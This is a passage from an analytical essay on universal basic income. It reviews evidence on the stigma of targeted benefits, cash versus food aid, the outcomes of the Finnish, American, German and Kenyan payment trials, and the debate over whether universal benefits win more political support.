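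The experiment had no neutral message, so it is unclear whether talk of community removed shame or talk of "the poor" added it. If talk of "the poor" added shame, many programmes are causing needless harm. FinDev Gateway's *Beyond "The Poor"* (2024), a post by members of the research team, reports that 97 percent of the 30 largest cash programmes in Africa have mission statements that dwell on recipients' vulnerability or low status. In a separate online survey of 1,400 potential donors, described in Stanford News' *'Poverty alleviation' and 'needy?'*, the wording had no effect on how much people were willing to give, though charities may fear that dropping this language would reduce donations.

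None of the three groups heard that the money was a right or that everyone would get it. The experiment therefore supports improving the messages in any cash programme, targeted or not, which would cost almost nothing. A supporter of targeting could say that this weakens the case for a UBI, since changing a leaflet is much cheaper than paying everyone, including surgeons. Sini Marttinen compared being in the Finnish pilot to winning the lottery, which suggests that people also form their own ideas about why they got the money, whatever the organisers say.

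### Cash or food

UBI supporters usually argue that cash is more respectful than food or vouchers because it lets people choose. Recipients may not always feel that way. *Is In-kind Kinder than Cash?* (Kassirer, Jami and Kouchaki, 2024) reports five experiments with 3,110 people on whether people short of food would rather accept food or money.

The first took place in Kibera, one of the settlements in the Nairobi message experiment. The researchers invited 500 people, most of whom had recently skipped meals, to collect either a bag of groceries worth 600 shillings or 600 shillings in cash. About 88 percent of those offered food collected it, compared with 80 percent of those offered money. When asked how the offer made them feel about themselves, people offered food used words such as "respected" and "cared for" more often than people offered money.

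Kassirer and colleagues think that people associate food with sharing within a community, and money with market exchange, in which they should give something back. They think this makes people who take money and can give nothing in return feel like failures. But only six of 243 people interviewed in the cash group mentioned shame, embarrassment or anything similar, compared with one of 238 in the food group. The researchers suspect that people were reluctant to say such things to the organisation that had just helped them.

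The gap in collection has other possible explanations. Nobody knew the value of the aid beforehand, so people who were offered money may have expected only a few shillings. In an earlier survey in Kibera, 56 percent said food aid was more common and 13 percent said cash was, so an offer of free money may also have seemed less believable.

The other four experiments were online and hypothetical. Americans imagined that the COVID-19 pandemic had left them at risk of going hungry and that an organisation had offered them food or money. When a charity made the offer, people were more willing to accept food, by 0.4 to 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, and they expected to feel slightly more shame about taking cash.

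When the government was the giver, the preference for food disappeared and people were about equally willing to take food or cash. They expected to feel the least shame about cash from the government, with an average score for negative feelings of 2.94 out of 7, compared with 3.68 for cash from a charity. Kassirer and colleagues suggest that people see government money as a fair return for the taxes they have paid. In the previous section's terms, this is entitlement by contribution, which doesn't require paying everyone.

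The result is encouraging for a UBI, since a government would pay it. It is also a reason for caution about pilots funded by charities, because some of the shame or gratitude that recipients report may come from who is paying. But participants only imagined poverty for a few minutes, and people who have dealt with a real welfare office may feel differently about government cash.

### Does stigma stop people from claiming?

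As many as half of the Americans eligible for government benefits don't receive them. Stigma doesn't explain all of this, because people also fail to claim when they haven't heard of a benefit, can't cope with the forms, or don't think the amount is worth the trouble.

In a field experiment published in 2019, Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo measured how information and help with applying each affected enrolment in food stamps. They studied 30,000 elderly people in Pennsylvania who were probably eligible but not enrolled. Over nine months, 6 percent of those who received neither enrolled, compared with 11 percent of those who received a letter saying they were likely to qualify and 18 percent of those who also got help with the application. Information and help together tripled enrolment, but more than four fifths of the people who got both still didn't enrol. Some of them were surely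 ashamed, while others probably weren't eligible or stood to gain very little. The experiment didn't measure how many people had each reason.

Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli tested stigma more directly in 2015, using the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), an American payment that tops up the earnings of low-paid workers. They worked with the tax authority to send different letters to 35,050 people who had not claimed the credit after a first reminder. Another reminder, a simpler form and a clear statement of how much money was at stake all led more people to claim, but messages designed to reduce stigma did not.

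Jessica Lasky-Fink and Elizabeth Linos got a different result in 2024, when they rewrote outreach messages about help with rent to be less shaming. Kassirer and colleagues estimate that this kind of change increases applications by about 40 percent.

These findings may be compatible. In the 2026 survey, help with rent and TANF were the most stigmatised programmes, while the EITC was among the less stigmatised, at least in how people expected others to see and treat them. A message can't remove much shame if there was little to begin with. Lasky-Fink and colleagues make a similar argument about why earlier experiments disagreed. The tax authority's messages may also have been bad at reducing stigma, since a sentence in a letter is a weak treatment for a feeling that may have built up over years.

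To look for stigma, Pablo Celhay, Bruce Meyer and Nikolas Mittag compared official records of who received benefits with what the same people told survey interviewers. Their 2022 paper found that recipients were more likely to conceal a benefit if few people around them received it, and less likely to conceal it when others were less able to observe their answer. Besley and Coate's first explanation predicts this, because receiving a benefit reveals less about a person when many neighbours receive it too. These findings are probably the best evidence that a broad programme is less shameful than a narrow one, though hiding a benefit from an interviewer isn't the same as refusing to claim it.

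The newest estimates suggest that shame matters more than other people's opinions. Among low-income respondents in the 2026 survey, those who scored one standard deviation higher on expected shame were 18.8 percentage points less willing to apply for a benefit. The figure was 12.3 points for negative views of recipients in general, and smaller still for expecting contempt or bad treatment. These are correlations between survey answers, and people who would never apply, for whatever reason, may say that they would be ashamed to. Stated willingness roughly matched estimates of real take-up across the programmes in the survey, with the clear exception of TANF.

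Lasky-Fink and colleagues also found that people with a low opinion of benefit recipients were more willing to accept work and documentation requirements. If voters who think this way get such rules passed, stigma creates some of the paperwork that keeps people out. An experiment that helps people with their forms then counts as evidence about paperwork, even though stigma is partly why the forms exist.

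### A targeted payment with little stigma

The US Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) is strong evidence that targeting doesn't always shame people. It goes only to workers on low incomes, and governments have expanded it for decades. Robson (2021), in *'You can improve the policy by attending to people's dignity'*, summarises a 2015 study in which Sykes and colleagues interviewed recipients. People on cash welfare (TANF) tended to feel hopeless, while those who got the EITC were more optimistic and more inclined to invest in their education. Robson suggests that the EITC's name helps because it implies that recipients have earned the money, and that getting it from the tax office rather than the welfare office also helps.

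The EITC meets two of Calnitsky's conditions: payment follows a formula, and the programme has a good moral image. It doesn't treat everyone alike, because people without earnings get nothing. This exclusion may be one reason for its good reputation. Everyone who receives the credit has earnings, so in Besley and Coate's terms, receiving it is evidence of willingness to work.

A UBI can't have that reputation, since it also goes to people who don't work, but it can be delivered in the same way. If most of the shame comes from the welfare office, a government could remove it by paying a negative income tax through the tax office, without also paying high earners. If the shame comes from being without a job, neither automatic delivery nor a better name would remove it.

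### What a payment to everyone would change

To find out which features of a programme cause stigma, Lasky-Fink and colleagues showed 4,000 people pairs of invented programmes with ten features varied at random. Respondents answered questions such as which programme they would be more ashamed to use and which one's users others would look down on. On every measure, they chose programmes limited to families of three with incomes below $10,000 more often than programmes with a limit of $58,000, by 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points. Stigma was also higher when more of the recipients were unemployed, immigrants, Black or women.

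Other features of a UBI increased stigma. Respondents were 1.9 points less likely to choose a programme as shameful if it provided goods or services instead of unrestricted cash. They also attached less stigma to benefits that ended within six months than to benefits that lasted up to five years. Conservatives thought programmes with demanding requirements were less shameful than programmes with few, and liberals thought the reverse.

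A UBI is the broadest possible programme, but it is also permanent cash with no requirements. In the experiment, broad eligibility had a larger effect than cash, which is a good sign for universality. But an income limit of $58,000 still leaves out many families. People may wonder whether a poor family will waste cash, yet never ask that about a payment they receive themselves. The experiment can't show whether this suspicion of cash would persist in a programme with no income limit.

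A universal payment would very likely remove the shame of claiming, since nobody would have to claim it or have a reason to hide it. It might not remove the shame of being out of work, because neighbours would still know who had a job. Calnitsky speculates that if a generous guaranteed income took away the fear of poverty, employers might come to rely on the stigma of unemployment to keep people in their jobs.

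The size of the payment also matters, because many UBI proposals are too small to live on and some people would still need means-tested help. In the town of 1,000, suppose a small UBI allows 40 low-paid workers to stop claiming the old benefit, and 60 people stay on it, including the 50 who would rather not work. Someone on the old benefit would then have a five in six chance of being idle, up from one in two. The 40 who left would be free of the stigma, but the other ten claimants, who might be disabled or caring for a relative, would face more of it.

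## Do unconditional payments strengthen agency and social membership?

Defenders of UBI expect a reliable income to relieve shame, give people control over their lives, and make them feel like equal members of their society. Several large trials of unconditional payments have published results, but most were designed to measure work and income, so evidence on agency and membership has to be pieced together from other questions.

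Researchers can study agency by looking at what recipients do. If the payments give people the power to refuse bad options, recipients should leave poor jobs sooner, hold out longer for good ones, and find it easier to leave a partner or a town. They might also plan further ahead by saving, studying or starting a business. Surveys can measure recipients' "locus of control", the extent to which they think their own actions, rather than luck or other people, decide what happens to them. The usual measures of social membership are trust in other people and in institutions, voting, volunteering, and time spent with others.

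All of these measures have problems. Payroll records look the same whether a woman quits her job to escape a bully or because she is drifting out of working life. People who have just received thousands of dollars may give positive answers out of gratitude.

### Four trials

| Trial | Recipients | Comparison group | Payment | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–2018 | 2,000 unemployed people | 173,222 other unemployed people | €560 a month for 2 years | The state |
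| Texas and Illinois, 2020–2023 | 1,000 people on low incomes | 2,000 people who got $50 a month | $1,000 a month for 3 years | Non-profit organisations |
| Germany, 2021–2024 | 122 people living alone | 1,580 people | €1,200 a month for 3 years | Private donors |
| Kenya, from 2018 | Every adult in 195 villages | 100 villages | About 75 cents a day for 12 years, the same for 2 years, or about $500 at once | A charity |

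The Finnish government chose recipients at random and did not let them opt out, so the results don't depend on who wanted to take part. Simanainen (2025), in *How Changes in Cash Transfers Can Affect Childbearing Among Low-Income Women*, explains that the €560 monthly payment was about the net value of the minimum unemployment benefit and that officials deducted it from other benefits. People who stayed out of work therefore got roughly the same money as before, but didn't have to search for a job or file claims to get it. Someone who took a job paying €2,000 a month kept the payment, which added 28 percent to their income before tax.

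The American trial added much more to people's incomes. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that recipients were between 21 and 40 and had an average household income of about $29,900, which the payment raised by some 40 percent. OpenResearch, the research organisation that ran the study, got answers from 96 percent of participants in its last main survey.

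Researchers at DIW Berlin, an economic research institute, reported the German results in 2025. The participants were volunteers aged 21 to 40 with net incomes between €1,100 and €2,600 a month, so the study left out both the poorest and the well-off.

The Kenyan trial is the only one of the four that paid everyone in a place. The twelve-year payment went to 44 villages, the two-year payment to 80 and the lump sum to 71 (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023, *Universal Basic Income*). Each adult had their own payment, and a woman who left her partner would keep hers. When researchers visited in late 2019 and early 2020, people in all three groups had received about the same amount, but only those in the twelve-year group expected more.

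### Do people stop working?

Recipients in Finland's basic income experiment did not have to look for work, and they kept the full payment if they found it. These changes had little effect on employment. During the first year, the share of people in work rose from 8 to 18 percent in both groups. In the second year it reached 27 percent among recipients and 25 percent in the comparison group, and recipients worked about 6.6 more days per person. The payment may not have caused even this gain, because the government tightened the conditions for unemployment benefits at the start of 2018, which affected the two groups differently. Kari Hämäläinen, who studied the employment records, concluded that for some of the unemployed, neither bureaucracy nor money was the obstacle to finding a job.

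The American recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job than the comparison group and worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week on average. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents. The drop came mostly from people leaving their main job rather than a second one.

These results are compatible. The Finnish payment made work more rewarding and hardly changed the income of people without work. The American payment gave people extra money whether or not they worked, so its results mostly reflect the income effect. A national UBI on top of existing benefits would be closer to the American case, but would come with a tax increase.

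The German recipients worked an average of 40 hours a week, the same as the comparison group. But with only 122 recipients, the trial could easily have missed a fall as small as the American one. In Kenya, households in the twelve-year villages worked slightly more hours than those in the comparison villages, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, the newest overview of the American evidence, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted at least 122 guaranteed-income pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Thirty were randomised trials with published employment results, and on average the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points.

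That average deserves less weight than the OpenResearch result it seems to contradict, because only four of the 30 trials paid as many as 500 people. *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* (West and Castro, 2023) compared 131 people in Stockton, California, who received $500 a month for two years with 200 who didn't. If about half of each group had jobs, chance alone would produce an employment gap of five percentage points or more between groups of those sizes over a third of the time.

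HudsonUP is smaller still. Langridge and colleagues interviewed the same 15 people at the start and after three years, and found that they had become better able to meet their needs, including for leisure, freedom and taking part in community life. But the $500 monthly payments began in late 2020, and most people's social lives improved between that first pandemic winter and 2023. Without a comparison group, the analysis can't separate the effect of the pandemic easing from the effect of the payments.

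### The power to refuse

Supporters of UBI may welcome a small fall in employment if people are leaving bad jobs or holding out for better ones. The American trial gives some sign of this. Recipients were more likely than the comparison group to have looked for and applied for a job, but they sent about 0.8 fewer applications over three months, down from an average of 5.5. Their spells out of work lasted about 0.8 months longer than the usual 7.8.

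Yet Vivalt and colleagues found no overall change in the quality of recipients' jobs across 35 measures, covering pay, benefits, stability and treatment at work. Hourly wages were 13 cents lower among recipients, and the researchers could rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. More recipients said they would insist on interesting or meaningful work, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of questions they had tested.

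The German findings are more encouraging. Recipients were more likely to change jobs or take further training, and they were more satisfied with their work, including those who stayed in the same job. Knowing they could afford to leave may have changed how they felt about their jobs. However, the participants were volunteers from childless households with modest but adequate incomes, and they probably had better jobs to move to than many of the Americans did.

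A trial that pays a thousand people scattered over nineteen counties also can't show whether employers would treat workers better if all of them could afford to leave. The Kenyan trial offers some evidence, because whole villages got the money. In the twelve-year villages, each household did about 100 fewer hours of wage work a year, from an average of 1,032, and a similar amount of extra work in its own non-farm business. Wages for farm and construction labour rose. Banerjee and colleagues think most of the rise came from greater demand for labour, since villagers were spending money from outside, though the pattern would also fit workers gaining the power to refuse jobs.

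There is little evidence on whether unconditional payments help people leave a partner. The American payments had no detectable effect on divorce or on whether people had a partner. Recipients were slightly more likely to say that they had ended a relationship themselves, but this could be due to chance. Only a third of participants lived with a partner at the start, including around 330 recipients. If one in twenty of those recipients wanted to leave but couldn't afford to, that would be about 16 people, far too few for the trial to detect an effect.

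In Kenya, the researchers asked women whether anyone had threatened or hit them in the past month. Reports fell in all three groups, but only the fall in the lump-sum villages was statistically significant. The Stanford Basic Income Lab describes two village trials with similar hints. In the Indian trial, more than half of the women who received payments in villages with a women's union said their household shared its income more equally, compared with 39 percent in the comparison group. In Namibia in 2008 and 2009, young women said they depended less on men and felt less pressure to exchange sex for money, but the study gave few details.

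Finnish dental records offer a modest example of refusal. *How an increase in income affects the use of dental care services* (Simanainen 2024) found that basic income recipients were 2.7 percentage points less likely to visit a public dentist and spent about €12 more on private care, a rise of 30 percent. Their overall use of dentists did not change. In October 2018, 45 percent of public patients with non-urgent appointments had waited more than three weeks, and some recipients apparently paid to avoid the queue. That is a gain in agency, but it also takes people out of the shared public system that Richard Titmuss's argument for universal services relied on.

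### Time, plans and a sense of control

The Americans mostly spent their extra free time on leisure. Time diaries on a phone app showed no meaningful increase in childcare, exercise, job searches or self-improvement. Recipients didn't spend noticeably more time with friends or children either. They did spend less time with their boss, the only change in whom they spent time with, but that drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

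Whether this counts as agency depends on how the word is defined. Someone who wants more rest and takes it has set a goal and acted on it, and Vivalt and colleagues think the main benefits of such a programme would be more choice over how people use their time and more consumption. These diaries give little support to the argument for UBI that people will use it to care for relatives or retrain.

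The payments changed recipients' intentions more than their major life decisions. Recipients became more willing to take financial risks and more likely to say they would start a business, but they did not start significantly more businesses. The payments had no significant effect on education overall, although recipients in their twenties may have studied somewhat more. Recipients were a little more likely to move to a different labour market, by 1.8 percentage points from a base of 12%.

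Recipients spent most of the money on everyday goods and services. They built up few assets, and their debts rose by roughly $1,000 to $2,000 relative to the comparison group. After receiving $36,000, the typical recipient had little more to fall back on than before. If agency means being able to refuse a bad offer, the payments provided it only while they continued.

The promise of future payments seems to have mattered more in Kenya. By late 2019, villages promised twelve years of payments had about ten more businesses and farms each than the comparison villages, which had 73. Villages promised two years of payments had only about three more, although both groups had received the same amount so far. The gap between the two groups could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12), but it is consistent with people taking bigger risks when they know the money will keep coming.

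Another sign of planning is paying into rotating savings groups, whose members take turns receiving the pot. Households in the twelve-year villages paid in $192 a year more than comparison households, which paid in $274, adjusted for local prices. In the two-year villages the increase was $22. The two increases are harder to compare because the question covered the three years up to late 2022, and the two-year payments had stopped by then.

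Lump sums helped businesses at least as much as the promise of payments for twelve years, but they improved people's mood less. In the comparison villages, 47 percent of people had scores that suggested depression. The share was 8 percentage points lower with the twelve-year payment, 7 points lower with the two-year payment, and 4 points lower with the lump sum. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the lump-sum households had invested their money and knew no more was coming if the investment failed.

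In the same survey, people in the twelve-year villages felt less in control of their lives than people in the comparison villages. Banerjee and colleagues write that the payment "seems to disempower the households even as it makes them happier". The effect was small, only marginally significant, and one of dozens they tested, so it may be noise. Or people who live on a stranger's promise may be more aware of how much depends on the stranger. Either way, the result counts against the assumption that a secure income makes people feel powerful.

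Gains in wellbeing can also fade. American recipients were happier than the comparison group in the first year, but not in the second or third. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern for stress and food security in *Does Income Affect Health?*, with large early improvements. A one-year pilot that ended with a wellbeing survey would therefore have appeared successful. Recipients did continue to exercise choice in other ways, such as spending about $20 more a month on medical care.

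According to the Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020), recipients surveyed at the end of two years were more satisfied with their lives, less depressed and less lonely than the comparison group, and more confident in their ability to influence things. The Nomad Today reports that recipients' confidence in their influence over their lives, finances and job prospects averaged 3.2 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 2.9 in the comparison group.

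But only 31 percent of the recipients and 20 percent of the comparison group answered. Response rates like these can create a difference where none exists. Suppose the payment had no effect, and 40 of every 100 people in each group were content. In the comparison group, a fifth of the content people and a fifth of the others answer, which gives 8 content people and 12 others. Among the recipients, 40 percent of the content people answer, perhaps out of gratitude, and 25 percent of the others, which gives 16 content people and 15 others. The response rates match Finland's, and 52 percent of the recipients who answer are content, compared with 40 percent of those who answer in the comparison group.

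The recipients also had more money, which makes it harder to credit the lack of conditions for their better wellbeing. Simanainen found that their average income was 9.2 percent higher than the comparison group's in the first year and 11 percent higher in the second. This was partly because people with jobs kept the payment and because the last unemployment benefit and the first basic income arrived in the same month. Minna Ylikännö, who led the research at Finland's social insurance agency, said the study could not establish with certainty that the basic income caused the better wellbeing.

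Researchers also interviewed 81 of the Finnish recipients. Many said the payment strengthened their sense of autonomy, while some felt pressure to find a job. Helena Blomberg-Kroll, who worked on the interviews, concluded that the payment made already active people more active but did not solve the problems of people in difficult situations. Interviews can't measure how common either experience was, but her conclusion seems a plausible explanation for why the averages changed so little.

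### Trust and taking part

The Finnish recipients also reported more trust in other people and in institutions, and some said the payment had let them volunteer or look after relatives. The survey's low response rate weakens the finding on trust as much as its other results. Still, this was the one trial in which a state stopped checking up on people, so it would make sense for them to trust the state more afterwards.

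The American trial measured membership more thoroughly and found almost no change. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports no effect on political participation, trust in government or support for democracy. Richer Americans vote more than poorer ones, but the results rule out an effect of the payment as large as that pattern would predict. Recipients felt about 2 points warmer, on a scale of 0 to 100, towards both their own racial group and others.

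The source of the money may explain some of the difference between the two countries. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* notes that non-profit organisations funded the American trial, so recipients had no reason to credit the government. Earlier studies of government transfers did find political effects, and OpenResearch suggests that knowing who is responsible for the money changes people's attitudes. If so, the American result is weak evidence about the effects of a payment that citizens receive from their own state. It still weakens the simpler claim that poor people take little part in politics because they are short of money, and that cash alone would fix this.

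Paying only some people can also do harm. Gomboc and colleagues describe a trial in Malawi in which unpaid girls who lived apart from the recipients showed more psychological distress than girls in the comparison group, while unpaid girls who lived with a recipient did not. The added distress disappeared when the payments ended. Paying everyone would avoid such resentment or disappointment. This finding is probably the most direct evidence for universality in these studies.

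The Kenyan villages should be the best place to look for a sense of membership, because neighbours got the money together. But the main results published in 2023 don't include a measure of trust or belonging. The closest substitute is participation in savings groups, because joining one means trusting its members with money. Households in the twelve-year villages belonged to over a quarter more savings groups than households in the comparison villages, but they may have joined because they had more to save.

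Even in these villages, people who moved in after the charity had enrolled the residents received nothing. The payments seem to have attracted newcomers, as the number of households rose by 13 percent in the lump-sum villages.

Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020) report in *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* that recipients had fewer social contacts than people in the comparison villages, though they did not shop or trade less. Having fewer contacts probably reduced infections in 2020, though in normal times it might count as a loss of community. It may even have been a sign of agency, since a secure income makes it easier to stay away from others.

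### What work provides besides money

If a payment is meant to support people without jobs, it matters whether money is what they miss most. Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley, Gregory Lane and Fatima Zahra tested this in a 2022 paper, *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*. They studied 745 people in camps in Bangladesh for Rohingya refugees from Myanmar, who had few chances to earn a living. They randomly offered some people paid work and others a weekly cash payment, and compared both with a third group.

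Paid work improved people's mental and social wellbeing substantially more than cash alone. Later, 66 percent of the workers were willing to continue temporarily without pay, which is striking because they were very poor.

The experiment shows that work can supply something money does not, perhaps a routine, a purpose or the feeling of being useful. It doesn't show that every job is better than a payment. The researchers designed the work themselves, and it may have been much more pleasant than night shifts in a warehouse. People in a refugee camp also have unusually little else to do. A parent or a student with an income and no job might miss work much less, and a UBI doesn't stop anyone from working.

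The American recipients seem to have agreed with the refugees about the value of work. Although they worked slightly less, there was some evidence that they came to see work as slightly more important for individuals and society, and even as a condition for getting government help. If jobs became scarce, a UBI would replace people's wages but would not give them anything to do with their time.

### From a trial to a permanent scheme

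People who know that a payment will stop have a good reason to keep their jobs. In the American trial, the reduction in work grew over time, then seemed to shrink as the end approached, when recipients also searched more for jobs. A permanent payment could therefore reduce work more than the trial found. The Finnish trial was also biased towards higher employment, but for a different reason. Recipients could combine wages with the payment for only two years, so they had a strong incentive to find a job while the offer lasted.

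The size of the bias depends on how people treat temporary money. If recipients spread a three-year payment over a lifetime, they would hardly change their behaviour, and a permanent payment would have a far larger effect. But the American recipients spent nearly all of the money as it came in, or used it to work less. They treated it more like a higher income than a windfall, so their response may be a reasonable guide to a lasting scheme.

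Permanent payments should also do more for agency. A tenant with three years of payments can leave a bad job, but she would be unwise to rely on them to sign a mortgage or start a long degree. The Kenyan comparison suggests that a longer promise changes people's plans, and it somewhat supports the idea that reliable money is worth more than an equal amount of unreliable money. But the twelve-year villagers also expected to receive six times as much, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reliability.

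Trials that leave most neighbours unpaid can show little about whether a universal payment strengthens social membership, so the American trial's finding of no effect on trust is not evidence against paying everyone. Useful evidence has to come from places that paid all residents, and researchers there have mostly measured other things. Banerjee and colleagues know of two evaluations of universal schemes, in Alaska and Iran, and both concentrated on work. In Alaska, where the dividend has no end date, researchers found no overall effect on employment.

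Outside money funded the village trials, so they could not show how people would see one another if their own taxes funded the payments. A surgeon whose taxes covered much of a cleaner's payment might see the cleaner as a fellow member of society with the same right to a payment, or as someone living at the surgeon's expense.

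## Do universal benefits win more lasting political support?

Taxpayers' opinions of the people who receive benefits affect how much money there is to share, because voters and their representatives set the budget. Arguments for targeting the poor usually assume that the budget is fixed. Many supporters of UBI reply that a programme for everyone attracts more votes and therefore more money, which leaves the poor better off even though they get a smaller share of it.

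The budget would have to be a good deal larger. Garcia-Fuente (2021), in *The Paradox of Redistribution in Time*, uses a formula that shows how much. Leaving out a correction for people who overtake others when the money arrives, it is

Fall in the Gini = b / (1 + b) × (G − C)

Here b is total transfers as a share of people's income before transfers, and G is the Gini coefficient of that income. C, the concentration coefficient, measures how the transfers are distributed. It is −1 if the poorest person gets everything, 0 if everyone gets the same, and 1 if the richest person gets everything. If G is 0.45, a means-tested benefit with a C of −0.45 that costs 5 percent of income lowers the Gini by about 0.043. A flat payment to everyone at the same cost lowers it by half as much, and would have to cost about 10.5 percent of income to match. In this example, universality reduces inequality more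 than means-testing only if it more than doubles the budget.

### The paradox of redistribution

In 1998 the Swedish sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme argued that the more a country targets its benefits at the poor, the less it reduces poverty and inequality. They called this the paradox of redistribution. In their account, universal benefits win wider political support, and their budgets grow by enough to make up for the smaller share that goes to the poor.

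Their explanation starts with the design of the programme. If only the poor receive a benefit, middle-income voters pay for it and get nothing back, so they side with the rich to keep it small. If the benefit covers them too, they side with the poor. This broader coalition increases public support for redistribution, which produces a larger budget. The larger budget reduces inequality more, even though less of each dollar goes to the poor. Good public benefits also give the middle class less reason to buy private insurance, which redistributes very little.

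Korpi and Palme tested parts of this argument with household surveys conducted in eleven rich democracies between 1982 and 1987. Countries with larger benefit budgets reduced inequality much more. Countries that targeted benefits more reduced it less, though this correlation was weaker.

The encompassing model, as Korpi and Palme called the system in Sweden, Norway and Finland, came out best. It was not a UBI, because it combined basic benefits for everyone with pensions and sick pay that rose with earnings. Korpi and Palme thought that under a flat payment, better-off workers would find the public benefit too small, insure themselves privately and lose interest in the public scheme. *In Search of a Paradox of Redistribution* (Coady, 2023) quotes their warning against "creating equality via equal public transfers to all". UBI supporters who cite the paradox often leave out this part of the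 argument.

### A vote on the tax rate

Gelbach and Pritchett (1997), in *More for the Poor Is Less for the Poor*, turned the political argument into a mathematical model. A policymaker splits the welfare budget between a payment to everyone and a payment to people without a taxable wage. Poor, middle-income and rich people then vote on the tax rate. The poor pay no tax and want the rate as high as possible, while the rich want it low, so middle-income voters decide. They will vote for some tax because they might lose their jobs or because they care about the poor.

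Suppose that 30 percent of people are poor, 50 percent can earn a middle wage of 1, and 20 percent earn 1.75. Each middle-income person has a one in ten chance of being unemployed, votes selfishly, and gets satisfaction equal to the logarithm of their income.

| | Targeted payment only | Universal payment only |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate that middle-income voters choose | 10% | 50% |
| Budget per head | 0.08 | 0.40 |
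| Payment to each recipient | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Income of a middle earner in work | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Income of a rich person | 1.58 | 1.28 |

Under the universal payment, a middle earner with a job gets back 80 cents of every extra dollar they pay in tax, because the rich pay more than their share. This makes insurance against losing a job cheap, so the middle earner votes for a lot of it. Under the targeted payment, the same voter gets nothing back while in work. The poor end up with almost twice as much under the universal payment, although the targeted one would give them more from any fixed budget.

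Gelbach and Pritchett proved as a general result in their model that a policymaker who treats the budget as fixed will target all of it at the poor, and that this is the worst possible choice for the poor once people vote on the budget.

The result depends on generous assumptions. In the model, even a 50 percent tax doesn't make anyone earn less, so the tax base stays the same whatever the rate. The policymaker also offers voters only two kinds of payment, one that excludes the working middle class and one that includes the rich, whereas a real legislature could exclude only the rich.

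### Does the chain hold?

Korpi and Palme could test the last part of their causal argument, but they had no data on the first part, the claim that a programme's design shapes coalitions and votes. Later researchers filled in some of the gaps, and the first part turned out to be the weakest.

Almost every study that compares countries has found that class divides opinion to a similar degree everywhere, although the theory predicts sharper divisions in countries that rely on means tests. There is also no clear evidence that the middle class joins the rich in opposing means-tested benefits. People in countries with more means-testing tend to be less keen on redistribution, so targeting may still reduce support for other reasons. Universal programmes have more recipients, may seem fairer, and give people less reason to argue about who deserves help.

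The link between support and spending is also uncertain. Clem Brooks and Jeff Manza found that governments spend more on welfare in countries where voters want them to. When the sociologist Lane Kenworthy re-examined the same evidence in 2009, he found no sign that spending rose within a country when support rose. He suggested that generous programmes might create their own supporters. If so, a UBI could become popular once it existed, but that later support wouldn't help to get it passed.

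Most researchers find larger budgets in countries with more universal welfare states, but larger budgets don't guarantee that benefits keep up with wages. Kenneth Nelson compared benefits in 18 rich countries between 1990 and 2002 and found that social insurance held up somewhat better than means-tested assistance, but both fell behind.

The last link, from larger budgets to less poverty and inequality, has the strongest evidence. But accurate targeting can make up for a small budget. According to a 2008 study by Peter Whiteford, Australia reduced inequality as much as France while spending half as much.

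### More countries and more years

Kenworthy also repeated the original comparison with newer data for ten rich countries. The link between targeting and weak redistribution faded during the 1990s and had disappeared by the 2000s. With only ten countries, shifts in two of them largely explain the change. Denmark had become more targeted, and the United States had become more universal as its pension system matured.

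Marx, Salanauskaite and Verbist (2016), in *For the Poor, but Not Only the Poor*, extended the comparison to 25 countries in the mid-2000s. The correlation between the concentration coefficient and the reduction in inequality was practically zero, at 0.06. Australia, Britain and Denmark all targeted their transfers strongly at the poor, but Denmark reduced inequality far more than the other two.

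Marx and colleagues then separated strictly means-tested assistance from everything else. Among the 18 countries with suitable data, those that focused this assistance more tightly on the poor tended to redistribute more (a correlation of about 0.33). The most redistributive countries combined broad pensions and family benefits with a tightly targeted programme. This fits the "targeting within universalism" that the American political scientist Theda Skocpol proposed in 1991, in which programmes cover most people and give extra help to those who need it.

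Brady and Bostic (2015), in *Paradoxes of Social Policy*, treated universalism and targeting as separate features that a country can combine. They studied rich democracies and a broader sample that included developing countries. Poverty was lower where benefits were more universal and where transfers made up more of people's income. Targeting was not associated with higher poverty or smaller transfers, contrary to what Korpi and Palme had expected. But as they had expected, people in countries with more targeting were less supportive of redistribution.

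The concentration coefficient may also be a poor measure of universality. A pension for every old person counts as targeted if most old people are poor, and by this measure the United States has a more universal welfare state than Denmark. Jacques and Noël (2018), in *Targeting within Universalism*, therefore built an index from the share of cash benefits that are income-tested and the private share of social spending. Across 21 rich countries, the index had correlations of 0.75 with social spending and 0.53 with redistribution, while the concentration coefficient was almost uncorrelated with redistribution. They placed Denmark among the countries that combine universal institutions with transfers that favour the poor.

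These correlations probably overstate the effect of universalism. A country where the state pays for most pensions and health care will have a low private share and a large public budget almost by definition, so the index partly measures what it is supposed to explain. People who value solidarity may also choose both universal benefits and more equal wages, without one causing the other.

Comparing a country with itself over time avoids some of these problems. Garcia-Fuente did this with 479 household surveys from 53 countries between 1967 and 2018. In Britain, the poorest fifth's share of all transfers fell from 37 percent in 1974 to 16 percent in 2018, yet transfers cut the Gini (on a scale of 0 to 100) by 7 points in 1974 and 18 in 2018. The pattern was the same in Ireland, Canada, Norway and Poland. In Mexico, the richest fifth's share of transfers fell from 66 percent in 1984 to 52 percent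 in 2018, but transfers still lowered the Gini by only 2.2 points.

Garcia-Fuente's explanation is that a programme for the poor can grow by adding people slightly higher up, who are often already paying for it. Each expansion gives benefits to some of these taxpayers, so fewer people pay in more than they receive. A programme that begins with the better-off can reach the poor only by taking money from its current recipients or raising taxes on them. On this account, a country that starts with a guaranteed income for the poor can still extend it to others later.

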